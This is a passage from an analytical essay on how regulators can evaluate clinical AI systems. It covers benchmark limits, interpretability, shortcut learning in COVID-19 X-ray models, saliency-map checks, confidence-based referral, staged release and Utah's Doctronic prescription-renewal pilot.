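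Stanovsky and colleagues imagine a chatbot inside a children's toy. A regulator writes three dangerous requests and three safe ones, and the toy handles all six correctly. But the dangerous requests happen to contain the word "help" and the safe ones don't, so a model that refused anything containing that word would pass. It would still answer a request for bomb-making instructions that didn't include the word. Stanovsky and colleagues conclude that nobody can currently know whether a benchmark, however large, indicates how a deep learning model will behave in future.

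That conclusion is too strong. A regulator who draws 2,000 messages at random from those a clinic receives can estimate the failure rate on that clinic's next messages without knowing how the model works. If the model gets answers right in the sample by relying on an irrelevant cue, the cue will probably work about as often on the next batch. Stanovsky and colleagues reply that developers keep adjusting their models until they pass, so a good score partly reflects quirks of the benchmark. This is a reason to use test cases the developer has never seen, but it doesn't show that testing is futile. Their argument is much stronger when conditions change, because a cue that works at one clinic may be missing at the next, and a random sample from the first clinic wouldn't reveal that.

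They consider explanations out of reach, and their own proposal does not depend on them. Even proving that a language model will begin every sentence with a capital letter, whatever the input, is in a class of problems that nobody knows how to solve efficiently in general. They propose that regulators sort uses of AI by the harm a malfunction could do. Games and spam filters would need only a warning label. For high-risk uses such as medical devices, a person would have to oversee every output and take responsibility for it, however well the system had scored. That rule would prevent clinics from using IDx-DR without a doctor, although FDA authorised it for that use.

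### Models that people can read

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, would avoid the problem by using interpretable models instead of black boxes. She calls a model interpretable if its designer restricts its form so that people can follow it, for example to a short list of rules. A black box is a model that is too complicated to follow or that its owner keeps secret.

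Developers often explain a black-box model with a second, simpler model that imitates it. Rudin argues that such an explanation must be wrong somewhere, since one that matched the original everywhere would make the original unnecessary. If the two models agree on 90% of cases, a user reading an explanation cannot tell whether it is for one of the 10% where they disagree.

A simple model that imitates a system can also give the same answers using different inputs. COMPAS is a proprietary program that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores, found that their model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on it too. Rudin objects that COMPAS may use only age and criminal history, which are correlated with race, and that the journalists' model may have been too simple to represent how COMPAS uses them.

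COMPAS is also her best evidence that a black box can be unnecessary. It needs more than 130 inputs, yet a model with three rules, based on age and the number of past crimes, predicts new arrests about as accurately. The long questionnaire also makes data-entry errors more likely. If staff mistype 1% of the entries, well over half of the forms will contain at least one mistake.

Rudin calls it a myth that an interpretable model must be less accurate. When her team worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the methods they compared differed by at most 1% in performance. Interpretable results helped more than the choice of method, because they let the team find and correct faults in the data. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) states that, for high-stakes decisions, developers should always aim for an interpretable model that is as accurate as the black box.

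Her evidence is strongest for data in tables with meaningful columns. She accepts that interpretability is much harder to define for images, and patients' messages are probably closer to images than to tables. A short list of rules is unlikely to work as well as a language model for interpreting them. Part of a system can still be readable, as with UpDoc, where fixed rules set the insulin dose. The company in the invented example could add a rule that sends every message containing "chest pain" to a nurse, whatever the model answers, and an inspector could check that rule in a minute.

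### Changing one thing in the input

When a model is too complicated to read, the most direct way to test a suspected cause is to change one thing in the input and watch the output. The company could take the 20 failed messages and move the sentence about the symptom to the beginning. If the sorter now gets most of them right, position matters. As a control, the testers could move a different sentence by the same distance. They could also move the symptom later in a message a few words at a time. A length limit would cause failures to begin abruptly at the 400th word, whereas a learned habit would make them gradually more common.

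An audit of COVID-19 models shows how much this method can reveal. In 2020 many research groups announced models that detected the disease on chest X-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) examined what such models had learned. The groups had mostly published instructions rather than trained models, so the auditors rebuilt the models, making hundreds of versions, according to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*.

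The weakness came from the training data. Developers had typically taken X-rays of patients with COVID-19 from one source and X-rays of patients without it from another, so a model could use any difference between the sources to tell the two groups apart. To reproduce this, DeGrave and colleagues combined 408 positive images from publications and websites with 112,120 negative images from a single US hospital. The models did well on new images from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on images from Spain. Simpler models did not narrow the gap, and it did not close when the researchers counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of the disease.

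The researchers then made saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influence the output. Some highlighted the lungs, but others highlighted the image's corners or the letters that mark the patient's left or right side. To test the letters' effect, the researchers swapped them between a positive and a negative X-ray. The model's predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. The researchers also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Only four of these swaps raised the negative image's odds more than the letter swap had, and none lowered the positive image's odds more than it had.

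A developer's list of failure modes would not have included this problem, because the models used the letters in both their right and wrong answers. Testing at a second hospital can also miss it. DeGrave and colleagues found that some cues, such as the patient's position, carry over between hospitals, so a model may still score well there without recognising the disease. They conclude that explanation should be required before clinical use. Knowing the cause also helped the researchers suggest a remedy. They told Physics World that every hospital should contribute both positive and negative images.

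### Searching for failing groups by computer

Testers can only change a cue they already suspect. Some researchers therefore use software to look for groups of cases on which a model fails, a technique called slice discovery. The software typically clusters failed cases for which the model computes similar internal numbers. An expert or a captioning program then tries to describe what the cases in each cluster have in common.

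When a method groups failures first and then looks for what each group shares, the images in a group often have little in common that a person can name. *HiBug2* (2025) cites several studies in which such methods struggled to produce coherent groups, and it reverses the order. A program first labels every image with visible attributes, then looks for combinations of labels with many failures. The resulting groups are easy to understand, but the method can't find a group whose common feature is missing from the labels.

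The results for chest X-rays are mixed. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) reports that automated discovery exposed meaningful performance gaps in both synthetic data and real images. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) found coherent groups in a public X-ray collection with its own method and two older ones. But *Beyond Metadata* warns that a group may differ in a real way and still mean nothing to a clinician. Zhang et al. (2025), in *GH-ESD*, note that researchers mostly test these methods on collections with simplified, artificial cues.

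Users also have to choose how many groups to look for, often by rule of thumb. *CB-SLICE* (2026) offers a criterion for this choice, which gave roughly five to ten groups in its experiments, but the method requires training an additional model based on concepts that people can name. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* describes a deeper problem. Engineers train networks to ignore irrelevant differences between images, so a network's internal numbers may leave out the difference in scanning that causes the failures.

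Slice discovery can therefore give a company a description of its system's failures that nobody had thought of, and sometimes a prediction of new ones. The company would still have to confirm the pattern on new cases, as with any pattern found after the test. To learn the cause, it would have to go back to changing inputs.

### Whether heatmaps can be trusted

The COVID-19 auditors used heatmaps to identify possible causes of failure, but some heatmaps depend very little on the model they are supposed to explain. Researchers have devised two sanity checks to detect this. In one, the tester replaces the model's learned weights with random values. In the other, the tester retrains the model on data with shuffled labels. The heatmap should change substantially in both cases, because a map that stays the same cannot be showing what the model learned. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026)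 notes that two methods, guided backpropagation and deconvolution, failed the check with random weights. It adds that a method can pass both checks and still be useless in practice.

Another test is to remove the parts of each image that the map ranks as most important and retrain the model. If the ranking is right, performance should fall more than it does when parts are removed at random. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) reports that several methods performed close to random rankings in this test. Later research found that this type of test is also flawed, because filling the gaps with a fixed colour can itself distort the results.

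Even an accurate saliency map shows only which parts of an image the model used. Rudin reproduces two maps for one photograph of a dog, and the map of the evidence for "Siberian husky" looks almost the same as the one for "transverse flute".

A regulator would mainly want to know whether a heatmap can warn a doctor that a particular answer is wrong. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) tested this in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* They trained two models on X-rays from one US hospital and examined 303,768 decisions by each, at that hospital, at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. They scored each heatmap by how strongly it concentrated on the chest. When a model flagged a finding as present, they checked whether this score separated correct flags from wrong ones. The next table gives the score's AUC for one of the models, with the AUC of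 the model's own confidence for comparison; guessing would give 0.5.

| Site | Heatmap score | Model's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training hospital | 0.484 | 0.646 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 |

The heatmaps had passed the random-weights check, so they reflected what the models had learned. But they detected errors no better than guessing at two of the three sites, and worse than the model's own confidence at all three. Combining the heatmap and confidence scores improved error detection negligibly at best. In Hanoi it made detection worse, because the combination was fitted to data from the training hospital, where predictions with concentrated heatmaps were slightly more often wrong. In Hanoi, those predictions were more often right.

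Part of the reason is mathematical. For the model in the table, the full map before the software discards negative values satisfies

sum of the map over all positions = number of positions × (score for the finding − a constant).

The heatmap therefore shows the same evidence that the score adds up, laid out across the image. A confident mistake comes from strong evidence for the finding, and that evidence is usually located in the chest, just as it is for a correct answer. Chapagai and colleagues tested only one way of summarising a heatmap and did not observe radiologists using heatmaps, so radiologists might still learn something from the details. But a developer who offers heatmaps as protection against individual errors would need evidence that they work, and this study found none.

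### Internal features and stated reasons

Researchers also look for causes inside the model. They find a pattern in its internal numbers that corresponds to a concept, such as chest pain, and then suppress or strengthen the pattern to see whether the answer changes. For the message sorter, this could show whether the model fails to detect the late symptom or detects it but gives it too little weight, two faults that would probably need different repairs.

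However, a model can detect a hazard and still answer badly, as in the clinical experiment that Konrad and colleagues cite. Tracing one concept also leaves most of the model unexplained. In early 2025, Stanovsky and colleagues judged that interpretability research still did not provide the guarantees regulators need, despite thousands of articles a year.

A language model can also write out its reasons, but these are more output from the same model. Rudin's objection to imitations applies to them, because a plausible reason may have played no part in the answer. Testers can check a reason by changing the input. If the sorter writes that it marked a message as routine because the patient wants a repeat prescription, they can delete that request from the message. If the answer stays the same, the request was probably not decisive. Chapagai and colleagues suggest testing written explanations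 the same way heatmaps were tested, by measuring whether the explanations detect errors at a new hospital better than the model's confidence does.

### Failures that change from run to run

The search for a cause in the input assumes that the same input will fail again. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how often this holds for language models, in research they did through a fellowship programme at the AI company Anthropic. They split a model's error on a question into two parts:

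error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the consistent part of the error, such as always choosing the same wrong answer, and variance is the part that changes between attempts. The researchers define "error-incoherence" as variance divided by total error. It ranges from 0, when all of the error is consistent, to 1, when none of it is.

If a system fails a case with probability q and otherwise passes, its average squared error on that case is q, its bias² is q², and its variance is q(1 − q). Across a suite, error-incoherence is the sum of the variances divided by the sum of the average squared errors. For the three patterns of failure that can produce a 98% pass rate, error-incoherence is 0.98 if every case fails 2% of the time, 0.5 if 4% of cases fail half the time, and 0 if the same 2% of cases always fail.

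Hägele and colleagues tested models from mid-2025 or earlier on science questions, programming tasks and safe behaviour, making at least 30 attempts per question in most experiments. When a model reasoned longer or took more actions, a larger share of its errors was inconsistent. This was also true when the researchers compared a model's longer and shorter attempts at the same question. Model size had no such steady effect. In one family of models, the larger ones made more consistent errors on easy questions, but on the hardest questions their errors were no more consistent and sometimes less so.

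Critics have questioned what the pattern shows. *Another short critique of the Anthropic Hot Mess paper* suggests that a long chain of reasoning can plausibly support more of the available answers than a short one, so the effect may come from the questions rather than the models. In the discussion of *Anthropic's Hot Mess paper overstates its case*, one of the Hot Mess researchers conceded that "coherence" was a confusing name for their measure of whether errors agree across attempts. Another defended the link with task length as extremely robust.

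A regulator can use the measurement without settling that dispute. If a message fails on one run in 50, its wording explains little about the failure, and asking for the cause may produce no useful answer. Repeating the run works better than asking for a cause. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several answers from one model, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, though they note that this may be impractical for agents whose actions cannot be undone. The company in the invented example could run each of its 40 failed messages ten times and look for causes only among those that keep failing.

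### Referring doubtful cases to a person

Opponents of requiring explanations reply that a clinic can manage without knowing why a system fails if it knows which answers to doubt. IDx-DR already rejects photographs it cannot use. Other systems can similarly pass a case to a person when their confidence is below a threshold. Raising the threshold lowers the error rate on the cases the system keeps but leaves more work for people. The next table shows how this might look for the 2,000 messages, starting with the sorter's most confident answers.

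| Share handled by the sorter | Messages handled | Failures among them | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2,000 | 40 | 2.0% |
| 90% | 1,800 | 24 | 1.3% |
| 80% | 1,600 | 20 | 1.25% |
| 50% | 1,000 | 10 | 1.0% |

If the measure of confidence were useless, the error rate would stay at about 2% in every row, whereas with a perfect measure the sorter could handle 98% of the messages without error.

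Referring messages to nurses reduces the clinic's errors only if the nurses fail on fewer of them than the sorter would have. When the sorter handles 90% of messages, nurses read the other 200, on which the sorter would have failed 16 times, or 8%. If the nurses fail on 3% of them, they add six errors to the sorter's 24, and the clinic's overall error rate is 1.5%. If the messages are so confusing that the nurses fail on 10%, the total is 44 errors, more than the 40 the sorter would have made alone. The company should measure how well nurses do on the referred messages rather than on typical ones.

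In the study by Chapagai and colleagues, a model's confidence was a useful but weak guide to whether its flags were right. At the Hanoi hospitals, 56.6% of one model's flags were wrong, and 42.1% were still wrong among the more confident half. Thresholds also transferred badly between hospitals. With the threshold set at the training hospital, the same model found 42% of the cases of fluid in the lungs there but less than 1% at Stanford, although it still ranked the Stanford images fairly well. Before relying on the thresholds, a hospital that buys such a system would have to reset them using its own labelled cases.

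Referral based on confidence cannot catch mistakes made with high confidence. If the software cuts off long messages, the model never receives a symptom mentioned near the end, so that symptom cannot lower its confidence. That could be why the error rate in the table hardly falls between 80% and 50%, even though nurses take on another 600 messages. Sending messages of more than 400 words to a nurse would remove 18 failures and require nurses to handle 120 messages. The regulator could therefore accept referral for low-confidence cases and ask the company to look for causes among the failures that remain when confidence is high.

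## The view that approval should be provisional and depend on evidence from use

Even thorough testing of the message sorter, with every failure explained, takes place before any patient depends on its answers. Supporters of provisional approval would let the clinic start using the sorter on a small scale, check its work closely, and relax the checks only if the results are good. The 98% pass rate would justify a trial, and continued approval would depend on how well the sorter performed in use.

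### A staged release of the message sorter

Suppose the clinic receives 10,000 messages a month and agrees the following plan with a regulator.

| Stage | Messages | What a nurse checks | Limit that stops the sorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 1,000 | Every message, before anyone acts on the sorter's answer | More than 30 failures |
| 2 | Next 4,000 | Every message, within a day | More than 30 failures in any 1,000 |
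| 3 | All later messages | A random 5% each month, about 500 messages | 18 or more failures in a month |

In the first stage the sorter adds little risk, because the nurse can correct its answers in time. In the second, patients get a faster answer, but an error can last for up to a day. The clinic saves labour only in the third stage, when nobody rereads most of the messages.

The monthly limit has to allow for chance. At a steady failure rate of 2%, a sample of 500 contains 10 failures on average and reaches 18 about once every 75 months. If the rate doubled to 4%, the chance of reaching 18 would be about 70% in the first month and 91% within two months. If the sorter did not get worse, the clinic would still have about a 15% chance of stopping it over a year. A lower limit would catch a decline sooner but cause more false alarms.

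The main advantage of this approach is that the cases come from the clinic. Nobody has to guess how often each kind of message will occur, and the developer cannot tune the sorter on messages that patients have yet to write. Sampling also continues after approval, so it can detect a decline in performance that begins when the clinic changes its software or a new disease appears.

### Approving changes in advance

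A clinic that collects failures will want the developer to fix them, but each fix produces a version that nobody has observed in use. FDA deals with this through predetermined change control plans, which Congress wrote into device law in 2022. FDA's 2025 guidance on these plans divides them into three parts:

- The *description of modifications* lists the specific changes the company intends to make.
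- The *modification protocol* explains how the company will collect data, retrain the model, test each new version against criteria set in advance, and release it.
- The *impact assessment* weighs the benefits and risks of the changes.

For the sorter, a plan might let the company retrain the model every three months and release a new version only if it sorted at least 98% of 2,000 unseen messages correctly and missed no more emergencies than the version before. The company would need to make a new submission for a change outside the plan, such as letting the sorter reply to patients.

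A new version usually has to pass another test before release, but a system can pass every test while its performance in use declines. Yoo and Bailey describe a request for comment, dated 30 September 2025, in which FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in use. The agency wrote that retrospective tests and fixed benchmarks provide a baseline but are not designed to predict behaviour in changing conditions. It asked what developers and hospitals measure, where their data come from, how large a decline should trigger a response, and how clinicians' use of a device changes over time. The request did not require monitoring, and it set no level of decline at which a company must withdraw a product.

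### The study behind Utah's renewal pilot

Utah has tried staged permission with a system that renews prescriptions, made by Doctronic, a company that runs a medical chatbot and a telehealth service. For $4, a patient can ask the AI to renew one of about 190 medicines that a clinician has already prescribed. The patient proves her identity and photographs the label or bottle. The system checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national record of dispensed medicines, then asks about side effects, allergies, other drugs and recent health changes. It either recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or refers the patient to a physician. It may not start a new medicine, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

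Doctronic's proposal to Utah relied on a study that the company's two founders co-wrote. The study compared the AI's conclusions with those of board-certified clinicians in 500 urgent-care telehealth encounters. The top diagnosis matched in 81% of cases, and the treatment plans aligned in 99.2% (496 of 500). Experts who reviewed the cases with different diagnoses judged that the AI had performed better in 36.1% of them. According to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026), these results convinced the founders that their system could renew prescriptions safely, and they also impressed Utah's Department of Commerce.

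The study is better evidence about urgent care than about renewals. An urgent-care patient describes a new problem, and the clinician decides what it is and how to treat it. In a renewal, the diagnosis and treatment already exist, and the main risk is that something, such as the patient's kidney function, has changed since a doctor last checked. The patient may not know about the change. A chatbot that takes a good history from someone with a sore throat has one of the skills that renewals require, but it may still fail to recognise requests it should refuse.

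The 99.2% also measures agreement with a clinician, who may be wrong. It can be much higher than the 81% because different diagnoses often lead to the same treatment. A study of renewals would need to include enough patients whose prescriptions should not continue.

### What the agreement allows

The terms appear in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement* (2026), which, despite its title, was signed on 23 and 24 October 2025. The state's licensing division agreed not to enforce certain rules for 12 months against the AI or the physicians whose names appear on its prescriptions. The agreement states that it "does not constitute an endorsement or approval" of Doctronic's technology by the state. A news release, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), nevertheless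 describes the pilot as the country's "first state-approved program" of its kind, although the state approved it as an experiment and did not certify the product.

The FDA has not certified Doctronic's system either. The agency declined to comment and described the matter as outside its purview, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Doctronic's executives would not say whether they had sought the FDA's permission.

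The signed agreement reduces physicians' involvement in three phases.

| Phase | Patients | Review by licensed physicians |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

The state later made the first phase longer. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines now moves to the second phase separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and only with the office's approval. In January, Becker's Hospital Review had already described the threshold as 250 per class. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check only 10% of cases in the second phase, whereas the agreement requires a review of every decision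 for the next 1,000 patients.

Doctronic has to send the state monthly reports that include how often physicians agree with the AI, and the state may end the agreement at any time for any reason. But the agreement sets no numerical limit that would stop the system. According to the office's FAQ, clinical pilots ordinarily have to reach a numerical rate of agreement before moving on. The Doctronic agreement lists "physician concordance rate" as a benchmark but gives no figure, so a reader cannot tell whether 91% agreement would count as success or failure.

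The agreement also doesn't require Doctronic to restart the count of reviewed cases after a major update, though the company promises continuous improvement and regular updates. One of its founders, Adam Oskowitz, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. If it did, a physician's review of earlier cases would be weaker evidence about the tuned version. Under an FDA change control plan, the company would have had to describe in advance such a change and how it would test it.

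### How agreement became both 91% and 97%

In May 2026 the state published results from the first five months, when Doctronic's physicians were still reviewing every renewal. Fierce Healthcare reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases. The first reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, that physician asked for more information, and a second physician reviewed the case. The first or second physician approved 97% of the recommendations.

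Out of every 1,000 recommendations, the first physicians accepted 910 and questioned 90. The second physicians sided with the AI on about 60 of the 90, bringing the total to 970. The calculation is correct, but the second review could only raise the rate, because no second physician reread the 910 that the first had accepted. If second physicians had reread those and objected to 5%, both physicians would have approved only about 86% of all recommendations. Statisticians call rechecking only the disagreements "discrepant resolution", and it makes a system look more accurate than a second opinion on every case would.

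The second opinions are still useful to the regulator because they suggest that many of the first physicians' objections were matters of judgement on which doctors differ. A fair report would give both rates and explain that 97% means approval by at least one of two physicians.

Neither figure covers the 28% of cases in which the AI did not recommend renewal. Physicians who reviewed its clinical referrals agreed with 69% and considered the other 31% too cautious. The following table applies the rates to 1,000 requests, assuming that the 69% agreement rate holds for all requests the AI did not recommend renewing.

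| | First physician would renew | First physician would not renew yet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI recommends renewal | 655 | 65 | 720 |
| AI does not | 87 | 193 | 280 |

By this count, the AI and the first physician agreed on 848 requests, or 85%. A program that renewed everything would have agreed on 742. More importantly for safety, the AI held back 193 of the 258 requests that the first physician would not have renewed immediately, or 75%. Under the more lenient count that produced the 97% figure, that share rises to about 90%. The state could publish these figures directly, since the agreement requires Doctronic to report separately how often the AI and physicians agree on acceptances and on denials.

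### The figures to September and the pilot's status

Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) gives later figures from data that the Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained. Between January and September, patients made 2,317 refill requests, and the AI completed fewer than 600. Physicians flagged 13 of the reviewed renewals over safety concerns, and both reviewers disagreed with the AI in each case. The company has publicly claimed 97% agreement with doctors and no adverse events.

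The AI therefore completed about a quarter of requests at most, although it had recommended renewal in 72% of cases in the earlier data. The two shares probably have different denominators. The 72% may count only patients who reached a clinical decision, leaving out any who gave up, failed the identity check or asked for a drug not on the list. A regulator would need to know what happened to the other 1,700 or so requests, just as FDA needed to know about the participants missing from the IDx-DR results.

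The rate of serious disagreement is uncertain for the same reason. The 13 flagged cases make up at least 2.2% if they came from fewer than 600 renewals, but about 0.6% if they came from all 2,317 requests. In the first phase, a physician can stop such a renewal before it reaches the pharmacy, whereas in the second phase the AI would already have sent it.

Fewer than 600 renewals have been completed, so at most two groups of medicines can have reached 250, unless the state also counts prescriptions that physicians completed. The state has also been slow to review the results. Fierce Healthcare's report on the May figures mentioned an independent review by the state, but according to Nonalgorithmic, the state was not checking the company's data until the autumn, when it used 10 volunteer clinicians.

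The pilot's first term ended in October 2026. According to the office's FAQ, the pilot would continue only if the office decided to extend it. Nonalgorithmic still described the service as available on 19 November, which suggests that the state let it continue, but the public record does not confirm an extension or its terms.

### What 250 reviewed cases would show

Suppose that physicians reviewed 250 renewals in one group of medicines and found no failures. By the zero-failure rule, the highest failure rate compatible with that result at 95% confidence is

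1 − 0.05^(1/250) = 1.2%.

The state could therefore rule out a system that made a dangerous error once in 50 renewals, but not one that did so once in 100, which would get through 250 cases without an error about 8% of the time. A system that made such an error once in 1,000 renewals would get through them 78% of the time. If the true rate were as high as 1.2%, the system would send out about 12 unsafe renewals among the 1,000 patients in the second phase before a physician looked at them. If neither phase produced a dangerous error, the upper bound on the error rate would fall to about 0.24%.

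These figures assume that cases are independent, but Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other founder, told Fierce Healthcare that many patients return almost immediately to renew a second or third medicine. If the system misses a patient's kidney disease when renewing one medicine, it may miss it again when renewing the next.

Moving forward by drug group can also miss problems with rarely prescribed drugs. The agreement's drug list has more than 30 cardiovascular entries, including common blood pressure tablets and flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms but can also cause dangerous ones. The first 250 cardiovascular renewals might not include any for flecainide. The state has since removed flecainide and the sedative butalbital from the list. It removed flecainide because clinicians objected, without waiting for a failure in use.

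The review so far has included some disagreement. If both physicians considered 13 of 600 renewals unsafe, the upper bound on the rate of such cases would be about 3.4%.

### The medical board's objections

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote to the state on 20 April that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, which urged the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They were concerned that the AI would authorise refills without the necessary clinical oversight.

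The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce replied in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a licensed physician was reviewing every renewal, several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, and the state could cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks. KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026) quotes the department as attributing the board's concerns to "misperceptions" about how the pilot worked.

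The state's reply is persuasive for the first phase, when the AI has little independent authority. But the pilot is meant to reduce human review over time, and the board was objecting to that reduction. The state's answer on the later phases depends on benchmarks for which the Doctronic agreement has no published numbers.

Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy and an independent observer, takes a middle position. In *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, she says the pilot has meaningful safeguards. In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, she considers most of the medicines low-risk but warns that permission for one use of AI in healthcare can quickly expand to many more.

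Utah has changed its procedure for later pilots. The office now has a working group with the medical board, and outside evaluators will vet new proposals (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) describes a pilot in which an AI app from Nolla Health prescribes eight acne creams and gels. Physicians review prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they go out, those for the next 400 in weekly reviews afterwards, and then at least 10% each month. A physician chosen by the board oversees the reviews. A hundred cases without a failure would still be consistent with a failure rate of up to about 3%, which is easier to accept when the likely harm is dry or irritated skin than when it is bleeding or an abnormal heart rhythm.

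### Records the system does not see

The most damaging criticism is that the AI may lack information it needs. Surescripts shows which medicines a patient has collected, but not laboratory results or a doctor's notes. Nonalgorithmic quotes four researchers who wrote in *JAMA Internal Medicine* that public documents do not show that the system has access to these records, and that "rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see". Without access, the rule for referring complicated cases would not be triggered by a blood test last month that showed failing kidneys unless the patient mentioned it.

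The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy examined this problem in its *Policy Memorandum* of 6 May 2026. It accepted that full health records could reveal a pregnancy, a decision to stop the medicine or a dangerous trend in blood test results. It also conceded that comparing the pilot with emergency departments was not a complete defence, because doctors there can examine the patient. It acknowledged that missing records matter most in long-term illness, where the pilot operates.

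But the office recommended encouraging access to records without requiring it. It pointed out that ordinary renewals often happen with little information too. Doctors covering for a colleague approve refills from a queue, telehealth services renew prescriptions for people they have never met, and Utah pharmacists may supply an emergency refill without contacting the prescriber. A strict requirement would exclude patients with no accessible records, and about 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. Under the office's proposal, Doctronic would ask patients to share their records or have a free telehealth appointment, and would note the reason if they refused.

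The memo's weakest argument is that the drug list already excludes the medicines for which records matter most. It says the list contains no drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, but the list includes metformin and statins, for which the memo says blood tests can be relevant. The memo also proposes requiring recent laboratory results for three medicines that affect clotting and for chlorthalidone, a diuretic. These safeguards are sensible, but the need for them supports much of the critics' point.

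Physician review in its present form cannot settle the dispute. Fierce Healthcare reports that the physicians judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If that information omits a blood test, the physician will probably approve the same unsafe renewal as the AI, and the case will count as agreement. The agreement rate could therefore reach 100% even if both were missing a serious problem.

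### Who bears the early risk

Staged release also raises an ethical objection. The first patients bear more risk than later ones, because nobody yet knows how often the system fails, while the company and later users gain from what the early cases reveal. People who cannot easily see a doctor may be the most likely to agree to use the system. Their consent means less if they do not understand that the system lacks their test results.

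Patients who are harmed may also struggle to get compensation. Doctronic's terms of service denied liability for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months' fees, whichever was greater. In May the state's office proposed that the company delete the malpractice waiver and stop applying the cap to renewals in the pilot. Nonalgorithmic reports that the researchers in *JAMA Internal Medicine* were still criticising a damages cap and compulsory arbitration in late August. The agreement preserves patients' legal remedies, and the company carries malpractice insurance, but those protections help only patients who discover the mistake and can prove it.

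Supporters reply that delaying approval also harms patients. The state's memo cites an estimate that failure to take medicines as prescribed is associated with about 125,000 US deaths a year. Pavelle attributes about 30% of the problem to obstacles in getting a prescription. Counts of the AI's errors do not include the risk to a patient who runs out of blood-pressure tablets because no appointment is available.

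That reply would be stronger if the pilot had measured the benefit. About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's public status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, acknowledged that the office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits because it had scheduled most outcome measures for later phases. To find out whether easier renewals keep people on their medicines, the state would need to compare users with similar patients who renewed in the usual way, or assign access at random. If early users are to bear the risk, the trial should at least be able to show whether the benefit meant to justify that risk exists.

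### Failures that monitoring misses

The same status page reported no serious safety incidents. That is encouraging, but how much it shows depends on who would have noticed one. Doctronic must tell the state about adverse outcomes of which it "becomes aware". A patient whose kidneys get worse over several months will probably go to another doctor, who may never learn that an AI renewed the prescription. Each method of monitoring can miss harm in a similar way.

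| Method | How it works | Failures it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | Patients, staff or pharmacists report harm | Harm that looks like the illness itself |
| Referral and override rates | The company counts how often people intervene | Wrong answers that nobody questions |
| Comparison of inputs | Software checks whether new cases differ from the test cases | New failures on familiar-looking cases |
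| Random review | Experts judge a sample of decisions | Rare errors, and facts absent from the file |
| Follow-up of outcomes | Analysts link decisions to later hospital visits or deaths | Slow effects, and effects with several possible causes |

Monitoring that follows up only the system's alarms is especially misleading. Suppose nurses at the hypothetical clinic reread only the messages the sorter marks as emergencies. They will find all its false alarms but none of the emergencies it missed. To find those, the clinic has to sample unmarked messages as well.

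Even random sampling usually misses rare errors. If the sorter makes a deadly mistake once in 10,000 messages, the clinic will have about 12 such mistakes a year. A nurse who reads 5% of messages has only a 46% chance of catching any of them, assuming she recognises the mistakes she sees. Reviewing more of the hazardous messages would help, but only if the clinic can identify them without relying on the sorter's answers.

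Reviewers may also miss errors because they see the system's answer first. A tired physician who opens a completed history and a recommendation to renew may approve the renewal more readily than if she had started with a blank form. The clinic can test for this by hiding the system's answer in some cases, or by inserting cases with known errors and counting how many of the errors reviewers catch.

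Supporters of provisional approval can accept these limits and ask for better monitoring. Utah could investigate its most disputed problem, missing health records, by studying patients who agree to share theirs. Physicians would judge each renewal first on the AI's file and then on the full record. Any changed decision would show what information the system had lacked. If 300 full records changed no decisions, the state could conclude with 95% confidence that missing records affected fewer than 1% of renewal decisions for similar patients. It would still know little about patients who refuse to share their records or have none.

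## Whether the test suite resembles deployment

All five views give some weight to test results, but the results apply to a clinic only as far as the test messages resemble those its patients send. The company in the invented dossier chose its 2,000 messages before any clinic used the sorter, so it had to estimate what clinics would receive. A regulator can ask how the company made that estimate and correct some errors in it without running new cases.

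### How to build a suite

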